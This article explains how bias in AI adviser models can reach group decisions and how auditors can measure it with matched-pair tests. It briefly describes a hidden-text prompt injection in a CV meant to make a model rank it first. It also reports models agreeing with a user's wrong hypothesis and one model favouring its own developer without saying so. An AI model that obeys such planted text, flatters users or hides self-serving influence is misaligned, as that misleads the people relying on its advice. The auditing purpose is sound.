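# Bias in generative AI advice and its effect on group decisions

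## How a model's bias can reach a group's decision

Many organisations now take advice from generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, a director may ask for a summary of the board papers, a grants committee may ask which proposals look strongest, and a recruiter may ask for a ranking of applicants. An adviser model is a model that people consult before making a decision themselves. If its advice consistently favours one sort of applicant, supplier or policy, their decisions may come to favour it too.

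An adviser model can recommend one option, rank many, summarise documents or draft text that people later sign. It can also act as a facilitator, taking part in a group's discussion by summarising, questioning or prompting. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with a language model's help and sorted the models' jobs into 17 roles. In some papers the model gave a second opinion or applied a fixed set of criteria. In others it argued against the choice people had already made, or combined a group's opinions into a consensus. When the researchers ran clinical diagnostic cases under different roles, changing the role alone could change the output. An auditor therefore needs to know what a committee used a model for, as well as which model it used.

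Consulting a model is already common, at least among board members who answer surveys about AI. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), in *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, found that 73% of 717 board members used AI in their board work or had experimented with it. They treat that figure as an upper bound, since respondents volunteered and more than half used AI daily. Users mostly gave AI routine tasks: 43% drafted communications with it and 40% had it pre-read or summarise board materials, while 20% used it for risk assessment. Only 13% of respondents felt comfortable with AI as a decision-maker, but it can still influence decisions, because a director who reads the summary and skips the papers knows only what the summary contains. The organisation may not know that its directors are consulting a model. Most respondents to a survey by Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*,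 were unsure whether their directors used such tools.

### A hiring panel and its shortlist

In an invented but ordinary case, five people sit on a panel to appoint an aerospace engineer, and 120 people apply. A personnel officer gives an adviser model the job description and the applications, and asks it to rank the best six and write a paragraph on each. All five members read the shortlist, but only some open the full applications. Each member scores the six candidates, then the panel meets and picks one by majority vote. The head of department, who has both the model's ranking and the panel's choice, then signs the appointment or sends it back.

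Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025. Some used models to write job criteria and scoring rubrics, and others used them to filter applicants or summarise interviews. Nearly all felt that they alone controlled the hiring decision, although many rarely checked the models' output. One recruiter had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. After ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on take-home assessments, the recruiter hired her. The recruiter saw this as correcting a prejudice, which it may have been. The shortlist seems to have helped change her mind, but she still considered the decision her own.

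### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic departure from a reference standard, meaning that the departures run in the same direction across many cases. The reference standard is whatever one compares the advice with, and people tend to leave it out when they argue about bias. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use the word neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. They point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, and argue that anyone who claims bias has to name the standard.

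Suppose the model's six names for the engineering post are all men. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the US figures that Danks and London cite. Six engineers drawn at random from that profession would include no woman about 61% of the time (0.922 to the sixth power), so the shortlist is unremarkable compared with the profession, though it looks heavily skewed compared with the general population, which is about half women. Neither comparison shows whether the model treated equally good applicants equally. To find out, the panel would have to change only the name on an application and see whether the ranking changed. Even if it did not, the shortlist would still fall short if the employer had told the panel to interview at least one woman for every post.

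Three reference standards cover most disputes about advice to a group: a correct answer, equal treatment of equal cases, and the group's own stated priorities. A correct answer is the easiest standard to use when one exists, as it does for a sum or a diagnosis that a later test confirms. In hiring it barely exists, because the panel may learn in three years whether its engineer was any good but will never learn how the other 119 applicants would have done. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the statistical definition of bias as systematic inaccuracy and finds it too narrow to cover the risks. For example, nobody can call the shortlist inaccurate, but people can still have good grounds to object to it.

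### Other reasons an answer can lean

Intrinsic bias is a systematic lean in a model's output that comes from its training, and it is the kind of bias that matters most to an organisation choosing a model. Three other things can produce the same suspicious shortlist, and each needs a different remedy.

One is random error. Most adviser models give somewhat different answers to the same request on different occasions. Write the score for an applicant on run *i* as

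x_i = s + b + e_i

where s is the score that the reference standard would give, b is the bias, and e_i is a random error that averages zero, with standard deviation σ. Averaging n runs shrinks the random part to σ/√n and leaves b where it was. With a bias of 2 points and a σ of 6, a single run tells the panel almost nothing about bias. After 36 runs the random part is down to 1 point and the 2-point lean begins to show, though the same lean has to turn up for other applicants of the same sort before it counts as systematic. So one odd shortlist proves little, and running the request again and again is a way to expose a bias and no way at all to remove it.

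The user's wording can also bias a model's advice. If the personnel officer asks for someone who will "fit a young, fast-moving team", the model may rank older applicants lower, and the remedy is to rewrite the request. In tests described in AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, testers posing as a policy analyst asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a politician in Germany's centre-left SPD and one from the office of a politician in the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to the SPD office favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the CDU office favoured caution about it, each with "medium confidence". AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but each email also set out its office's own worries, so the test cannot show which of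 the two changed the answer. Similar changes elsewhere in these small-scale tests sometimes had no effect.

A more controlled comparison from the same work changed only the source of a paragraph in favour of nuclear power. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. The model's readiness to adjust to such cues presumably comes from training, which slightly blurs the distinction between a lean caused by wording and an intrinsic bias. But a lean caused by wording shifts or reverses when the wording changes, while an intrinsic bias persists across many neutral phrasings of the question.

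A third party can also manipulate the model deliberately. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank that CV first. This bias is intentional, benefits one person, and disappears when the hidden text is removed. Security checks on incoming documents are the right defence. Switching to a model with less intrinsic bias may not help.

### From the output to one person's judgement

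A model's intrinsic bias passes through four steps before it can affect the appointment. The model's output has to be biased in the case at hand, that output has to shift a member's judgement, the group has to combine its members' judgements, and a reviewer has to accept or override the result. The bias can grow, shrink or vanish at any step.

Suppose the model scores graduates of one famous university 2 points higher, out of 100, than equally good graduates of other universities, and the panel meets only the top six applicants. The bias won't change the shortlist if the sixth applicant leads the seventh by 10 points, but it can decide which of them the panel meets if they are a point apart. Some of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed also had a model write the rubric, and if that rubric has the same bias, a model that ranks applicants against it will bias the result further.

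The next step is a panel member reading the list. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the candidates scored, so the member may think the first candidate is clearly better than the second when only half a point separated them. The member's judgement then shifts by more than the model's output did. Panels often also have a member who has read all 120 applications, and that member may disregard the ranking, in which case their judgement doesn't shift at all.

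Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separate the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A hiring panel makes an error of commission when it interviews a weak candidate because the model ranked him third. It makes an error of omission when nobody opens the application of a strong engineer whom the model left out. The second mistake is much harder to catch because the panel has no suggestion in front of it to question. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) lists complex tasks and time pressure, both usually present when shortlisting 120 people, among the conditions that may increase over-reliance.

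A model's good record can make these errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more of them when people worked with constantly accurate automation than when its accuracy varied. The panel may therefore check a bad shortlist less closely if the model's shortlists are sensible nine times in ten.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice that one would accept from a person. Anecdotes rarely include that comparison. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification, but nobody can know whether the crew would have believed an officer who told them the same thing. An experiment can test this by varying the adviser. Kahn and colleagues had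 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, receive advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets showed less algorithm aversion than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. Groups can differ in how they respond to a model's advice, so the same biased shortlist could well influence two panels by different amounts.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats automation bias, complying too much with a model's advice, and algorithm aversion, complying too little, as opposites. Kahn and colleagues add that a person without automation bias isn't necessarily averse to machines and may simply give the advice the weight it deserves. Aversion reduces how much of a model's bias reaches the decision, but it also leads people to reject good advice. A group member who marks candidates down because the model favored them introduces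 a new bias in the opposite direction.

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already prefers. For example, a member who likes candidates from large manufacturers may cite the model's ranking when it puts such a candidate first, but call these systems unreliable when it doesn't. The model's bias then influences her only where it matches her own, and she becomes more certain of her original preference. She may follow the model half the time, which would look like independent judgment to anyone who counts only how often members agree with it.

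### From five judgements to one appointment

The way a panel combines its members' judgements can reduce or amplify the effect of a model's bias. On a five-member hiring panel that averages scores, if the model's shortlist adds 5 points to one member's score for a candidate, the candidate's average rises by 1 point. If it adds 5 points to every member's score, the average rises by 5. If the panel decides by majority vote instead, one extra vote caused by the bias doesn't change the result for a candidate who would otherwise have had one vote, but it gets the job for a candidate who would otherwise have had two.

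Five people who read the same shortlist from a model will have difficulty correcting one another. AlgorithmWatch warns that when officials put similar questions to chatbots, their apparent consensus may be convergence on similar chatbot answers. Discussion can help if a member who opened the full application mentions a patent that the model's paragraph left out, but it can also hurt if four colleagues who have all read that paragraph persuade her that the patent can't have mattered.

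The reviewer, here the head of department, acts last and can accept the result or override it by departing from the model's recommendation. An override removes the bias when the reviewer knows something relevant that the model's output left out or got wrong, but it can also replace the model's bias with the reviewer's own. A reviewer who works from the model's six paragraphs has little information for correcting them. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts AI summaries of interviews in the file for the hiring manager, and that people very seldom go back to the transcripts. The head of department also never sees the 114 applicants whom the model left off. She can turn down the engineer the panel chose and ask for another name, but that name will come from the same list of six unless somebody goes back to the full set of applications.

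## Which biases to look for and where they come from

Researchers have tested models for dozens of biases, more than any committee has time to check. A group can choose which ones to check by looking at what it is deciding between, what it will ask the model for, and which irrelevant details of the case could change the model's answer. Most boards and panels need to consider unequal treatment of people or suppliers, errors in weighing options, political or value leanings, and conventional advice that ignores the circumstances.

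### Unequal treatment

A model treats people unequally when its advice changes with a feature that should make no difference, such as a person's name, age or face. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bowen and colleagues (2025) found strong racial biases in models' mortgage underwriting, and that prompts requiring unbiased decisions reduced them. Photographs and video carry a similar risk. *Social Biases in Generative AI* (Gurkan and Njoki, 2025) found that AI ratings of faces correlated strongly with human ratings for nearly all the first impressions it examined. A panel that lets a model score video interviews could therefore bring back the snap judgements that structured interviews are meant to prevent.

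Prestige is harder to classify. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built sets of job applications in which one candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. They doctored a weaker application, for example by adding an MIT degree and a leading role at Google, or a chief executive's recommendation. Across hiring, paper review and shopping tasks, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 frequently chose the doctored option, although they could identify the best one. But an invented degree is manipulation by a third party, and a human reader who couldn't check it would probably count it too, since education was one of the criteria. The test does suggest that famous names strongly influence these models.

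AI models can also favor well-known suppliers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands took nearly all of the models' recommendations when the products were otherwise identical. This advantage disappeared when the products differed in quality, and product features then explained 82% of the variation. A purchasing committee is most exposed to this bias when it gives the model little more than a list of supplier names, because the model can then compare them only by reputation.

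### Errors in weighing options

A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from describing the same outcomes differently. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between keeping a third of something for certain and gambling on keeping all or nothing. One scenario described the safe option either as saving 200 of 600 people from a disease or as 400 of them dying. Over four such scenarios, GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time when the wording was about gains and 38% of the time when it was about losses. Across the six models tested, the gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

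More information helped some models. When models first read four cards with details about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, compared with 60 without the cards. Most of the cards also counted against the gamble, which may have pushed models towards the safe option whatever the wording. A board deciding on a factory closure could well get different AI advice depending on whether its briefing paper describes the 200 jobs a plan would save or the 400 it would cut.

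Loss aversion, a related bias, means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as loss-averse when it turns down a gamble that pays off on average because the gamble might lose. An investment committee that followed such a model's advice would pass over good but risky projects. In one set of tests, ChatGPT-4o showed very little loss aversion until researchers gave it reports of loss-averse people (described later).

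Anchoring is over-reliance on whatever comes first, usually a number. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for it in models that search for documents before answering. They invented small fictional worlds so the models couldn't answer from memory. They then swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong answer. Putting the misleading result first raised the rate of that wrong answer by 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When they instead gave each model all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models.

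The two models failed differently. When the misleading result came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, but never gave the wrong answer in those 58. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. A grants committee that asks a model to check an applicant's claims online could run into either problem, but could detect only the first from a list of the pages the model opened.

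Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would do more good. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). On the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

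In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. Most models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An ethics committee, for example, could get a "no" to both "Should we suspend the trial?" and "Should we let the trial continue?" People's answers showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

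Findings like these can change with small differences in the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to the change. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. The rewording in Cheung and colleagues' second study guards against part of this problem, but a committee still can't assume that a bias measured with one set of prompts will be the same size with its own.

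### Political and value leanings

A model has a political leaning if its answers favour one party or programme across many neutral wordings of the question. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites this result among the known biases of language models. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since, so a council or ministry has to test the version it uses. It also has to hide the tester's politics from the model, because a model that adjusts to the asker, as may have happened with AlgorithmWatch's emails, will seem to lean the same way as the tester.

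Some biases are not partisan. Nine of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, for instance over saving water in a drought, and the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. They were also more willing to help a competitor. The trustees of a charity may share that priority, but the directors of a company negotiating with a rival would at least want to know about it. The reference standard for this kind of bias is the group's own stated priorities, so a group that has never stated any will find it hard to tell whether the model is biased.

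Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that removing such a bias requires choosing what to replace it with. They describe a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car biased towards inaction stays on course, which is no more neutral than turning. Their argument is weaker for framing, because two descriptions of the same outcome should get the same answer whatever the group values. They would still keep a framing bias where it serves people well.

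### Conventional strategic advice

Strategic advice is biased towards convention when a model recommends the same familiar course to organisations whose circumstances call for different ones. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises two 2026 benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt to change, respond to competitors and set a company apart from its rivals. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. A model is therefore likely to suggest a course that many firms have written about before it suggests a less common one. This is useful for a routine policy but not for a strategy whose value depends on rivals not having thought of it.

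Management advice may also be biased. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study in which managers used ChatGPT on a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions. They were more likely to propose solutions based on control than on people. A board that consulted the same tool about absenteeism might get more advice about monitoring than about workload.

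This evidence is weaker than the evidence on framing or anchoring. A model can suggest an unremarkable strategy without suggesting the same one to everybody, and tighter control may have been a sensible answer to the managers' problem. Showing the bias requires changing the circumstances and finding that the advice stays the same. For example, a board could describe its company once with ample cash and once with only enough for three months, and see whether the model recommends the same expansion both times.

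### How training produces a bias

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns which words tend to occur together and reproduces the most common patterns. Dentella and colleagues give the example that if "philosopher" is more closely associated with men's names, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man. This can happen even if no text says that women can't be philosophers. Decision biases can enter in the same way, since people write differently about a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate, even though the rates are equivalent, and the model learns from both.

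Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of instructions and good answers. Most also use preference training, in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to give answers that agree with its users.

Xiao and Yu found a case of such agreement, though their experiments don't identify its cause. They gave each model a wrong hypothesis along with the question. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 42 points lower than with no hypothesis, apparently largely because its searches found the contrary evidence much less often. Claude Opus 5's accuracy did not fall. If a committee chair writes "the second bid looks strongest to me, please check", one model may actually check the bid while another may just agree with the chair.

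Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned versions of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored every version on 32 biases. Versions that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than versions that shared fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well the versions cluster, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

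Cheung and colleagues' fourth study suggests otherwise. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that these biases came from the effort to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

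The two findings can be reconciled. Itzhak and colleagues measured, among other biases, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After the original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most versions kept the direction of their bias when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data. So pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, and fine-tuning seems to have brought it out. The experiment used only instruction data, so it did not test preference training. For an organisation buying advice, this means that a vendor's update can change a model's biases even if the underlying model is the same, and that two products built on the same pretrained model may not give independent second opinions.

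### Imitation of what people do

A model can also pick up a bias from a report of other people's behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran four studies of this with ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They began with social proof, the assumption that something is good because other people endorse it. They invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people favoured one, for instance by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

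When the certain sum was 10 units, the same as the lottery's value, following the crowd cost nothing, and 37.5% of the simulated participants took the sum in the popular currency, Tenits, but not in the other. When it was 5 units, half the lottery's value, 17% still made these choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih admit that this may not be irrational, because people might have had a good reason to like Tenits.

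Their second study removed that possibility. They now told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would who thought the currencies equal. If a Tenit is worth *t* and a Tana is worth *a*, the choice shows only that

12*t* ≥ 11*a*

and equal values satisfy that comfortably. The models nevertheless favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before. ChatGPT-4o's written answers show where the reasoning failed: in every session it took the choice as a sign that people liked Tenits, and so ignored the amounts. The prompt made this mistake easier, however. It introduced the examples by stating that people "tend to treat them differently", which implies a preference whatever the numbers are.

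The third study moved to loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih described a made-up experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that won them $6 or lost them some other amount. In one version most people refused to risk $5. In the other, most accepted even a $6 loss. The models then faced the same tosses, and the researchers calculated a coefficient λ, the weight of a dollar lost relative to a dollar gained. For example, a model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 one gets

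λ = (6/4 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.35

ChatGPT-4o's average λ was about 1.24 after reading about cautious people and 1.07 after reading about bold ones. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93, respectively. Describing the experiment as having 10,583 participants rather than 43 made no detectable difference, even though a sample of 43 is poor evidence of how other people behave.

In the fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models the abstract of one of three real reviews, which put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. All three present loss aversion as a bias, which a careful reader might take as a warning. ChatGPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.04 after the abstract reporting the weakest bias, and 1.79 after the one reporting the strongest. After that paper's full text, it was 1.52. Qwen's λ changed in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 with the weakest report to 1.17 with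 the strongest.

Yechiam and Tarabeih's test does not fully support their conclusion that papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. They told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that applied the paper's findings to its own choices was arguably following instructions. They also put the research reports in the prompt, so the test does not show how strongly the same papers would influence a model as a small part of its training text.

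For a committee, the prompt is the more practical worry. People paste in surveys of what competitors do, minutes of past decisions and consultants' accounts of "best practice", and the model may repeat these as a recommendation. In a follow-up, Yechiam and Tarabeih had ChatGPT-4o answer all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. Reports of how people behaved then changed its answers only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying people did not reduce its expected winnings.

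### Whether stronger models are less biased

Vendors' newer models are better at mathematics and programming, but Bini and colleagues found that their judgement improved only on some kinds of question. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the stronger models answered more like people and less rationally. Claude 2 gave one typically human answer, Claude 3 Haiku three and Claude 3 Opus four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences explains this shift towards human-like answers, but they did not test it. All these models are now old.

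Operations decisions allow a stricter test, because some have a right answer. In the newsvendor problem a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, and leftovers are worthless. With price *p*, unit cost *c* and uncertain demand *D*, the most profitable order *q** satisfies

P(*D* ≤ *q**) = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) set the price at 12 and made every level of demand from 1 to 300 equally likely. If each unit costs 3, a shop should stock 225 units, enough to meet demand 75% of the time. If each unit costs 9, it should stock 75, enough to meet demand 25% of the time. They compared three models' average orders over 15 rounds with those of people in an earlier experiment.

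| | Order at high margin (best: 225) | Order at low margin (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

The right decision was to order 150 more units of the more profitable product than of the less profitable one. People ordered 43 more, and the two GPT models ordered only about 7 more. LLaMA-8B ordered more of the less profitable product.

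Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 was the most irrational and GPT-4o performed near-optimally, but their figures are mixed. GPT-4 was furthest from the best order quantity at the low margin but closest at the high one, and GPT-4o came near the best quantity at both margins only when demand followed a skewed distribution. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4, so it is unclear which model should count as stronger. In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen explains that GPT-4 would work out the correct quantity and then adjust it in the name of risk management, even where no order could lose money. Chen adds, without giving figures, that biases persist in newer models, though not always for the same reasons.

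More recent tests don't show a general improvement either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with matched models or settings that don't. The test used 30 management scenarios and seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning version was not less biased in any of the four model families, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. All seven models were prone to anchoring, and framing shifted their answers in the opposite direction from people's.

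That last result conflicts with other work. Chandramouli and Gernand found framing effects in the same direction as in humans. They also summarise a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. Different tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Kraishan used managers' decisions on a scale of 7 or 11 points, while the other two studies used choices between risky prospects. A claim that a model "resists framing" is therefore of little use unless the vendor can say what sort of question it applies to.

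Xiao and Yu's results make it even harder to rank models by strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of two versions, was more easily misled by the first search result than the faster GPT-5.6 Luna, at 45.5 points against 33. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5 did slightly worse than the small Haiku 4.5 on the same test. But when the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, Haiku's accuracy fell by 15 points, while Opus's didn't fall at all. The stronger model is a reasonable choice for questions whose answers can be calculated. For other questions, an upgrade is a reason to repeat the tests.

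### A list for the hiring panel

A five-person panel appointing an aerospace engineer can leave party-political bias off its list of biases to look for, since little in the applications relates to party politics. It should give priority to biases that could determine who makes the shortlist.

1. Does the ranking change with a name, an age or a career break?
2. Does a famous university or employer add points beyond what the job criteria justify? The panel has to settle first how much it wants such a background to count.
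3. Does an applicant do better by coming first in the file, or because the personnel officer's note mentions a favourite?
4. Does "Should we interview her?" get the same advice as "Should we turn her down?" A model that leans towards "no" will fail this one.
5. Does a reference that reads "late on three projects out of twelve" count for less than "on time on nine out of twelve"?
6. Does the model favour the usual career path? An engineer from motor racing may suit this post better than the advice suggests, and a description of past appointees in the request could make the lean worse.
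7. Does it prefer applications that a model wrote or polished?

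## Measuring bias in a model's advice

The hiring panel wants to know whether its adviser model ranks applicants differently because of their names. It can't find out from the shortlist alone, which doesn't show how the model would have ranked the same applicants under other names. The model's explanations aren't reliable either. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models two prompts in which a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. The prompts differed only in the company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the company had affected its answer.

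An auditor can run a matched-pair test on any case by giving the model two versions that differ in one irrelevant feature and recording which version its advice favors.

### Setting up the test

The auditor starts by choosing the reference standard. When only the names differ, the standard is normally equal treatment of equal cases, so the model should choose each version equally often. If the employer has told the panel to interview at least one woman for every post, that is a second standard, and a slight preference for women might meet it but breach the first. The panel should decide which standard to apply before it sees any results.

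Next, the auditor takes real applications from earlier rounds and makes a pair of copies of each. The copies differ only in the name and in details that must match it, such as a pronoun in a reference. Each group needs many names, because a single name also suggests an age and a social class.

The auditor then keeps the prompt and the model version constant. The prompt should be the one the personnel officer actually sends, with the same job description and settings, and the auditor should record the exact model version.

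Auditors give the model each pair of options twice, once in each order, because it may favor whichever comes first. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), GPT-4 chose the first of two product descriptions about 75% of the time. An auditor who always put the men's CVs first could mistake this order effect for a preference for men.

Finally, the auditor repeats each request several times, to reduce random error, and records the majority choice for each order.

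### Calculating the score

Suppose, in an invented test, the auditor has 400 matched pairs of CVs, with a man's name on version A and a woman's name on version B. The model prefers A in both orders in 140 pairs and B in both orders in 80. In the other 180 its choice switches with the order, and the auditor counts these as ties. The signed preference score is wins minus losses, divided by all the pairs tested:

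S = (140 − 80) / 400 = 15%

The score would be 100% if A always won, −100% if B always won, and zero if they won equally often. Its 95% interval is

S ± 1.96 × √{[(140 + 80)/400 − S²] / 400} = 15% ± 7%

so the data fit a lean of anything from about 8% to 22%. A sign test uses only the 220 decided pairs, which should split about evenly if the name makes no difference:

z = (140 − 80) / √220 ≈ 4

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero less than once in 10,000 tests.

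An order effect is a change in the model's choice caused only by which option comes first. Here the choice switches with the order in 180 of the 400 pairs, or 45%. Repeat runs are needed to interpret this figure, because a model that chose at random would also switch in about half the pairs. The auditor should check that the model makes the same choice each time it sees the same order, and then count how many switches favour each position. If 150 of the 180 switches favour whoever comes first, applicants near the top of the file have an advantage unrelated to their names.

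A strong order effect also makes a lean look smaller than it is. *AI-AI Bias* gives the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks AI-written text nine times in ten. With each order equally common, AI-written text wins

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

of the time, so a 90% preference looks like a 58% one. In the invented test, the score among decided pairs alone is 60/220, or 27%. The auditor should report both figures. The 15% describes the model as the panel uses it now, and the 27% is a warning that the lean could grow if someone fixed the order effect and did nothing else.

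The interval above assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If the auditor made them by putting four pairs of names on each of 100 CVs, a quirk in one CV could affect four results, and the true interval would probably be wider. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had the same problem in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which used four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 job adverts. They resampled whole adverts 2,000 times, recalculated the gap each time and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval.

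With 400 pairs and this many ties, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 10%. Detecting a score of 5% just as reliably would take about 1,700 pairs, so a panel that tests 400 and finds no lean has ruled out only a large one. An auditor who tests twenty features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm and needs to correct for it.

### Comparing the lean with a real difference in merit

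To interpret a score of 15%, the panel needs to know what score a relevant difference would produce. The auditor can find out by keeping the name the same and removing a required qualification from one version of the CV. If the complete CV then scores 80%, the name matters far less than the qualification, but if it scores 20%, the name matters almost as much.

The score doesn't measure how much merit the bias is worth, because a tiny advantage may be enough to win every close pair. A more useful measure is how much extra experience version B needs before the score returns to zero. If it needs two years, the panel can say that a woman's name hurts an applicant's chances as much as having two years' less experience. Panel members will understand that better than a percentage.

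This comparison also identifies a model that treats everyone equally because it hardly distinguishes between CVs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs, adding or removing known qualifications, and ran them through four open models. For a software engineering post, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic CV an average of 72 out of 100. It gave 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications and 81.2 after they added three desirable ones. When they asked for a yes or no instead, it shortlisted every version every time. A test for name bias using that yes-or-no prompt would probably find none, because almost nothing on the CV could change the answer.

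A related check is to add a bias of known size to the results and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this with models' rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The interval for the smaller estimate included zero, so the analysis could not reliably have found a real bias that small.

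### Gender and order in twenty models

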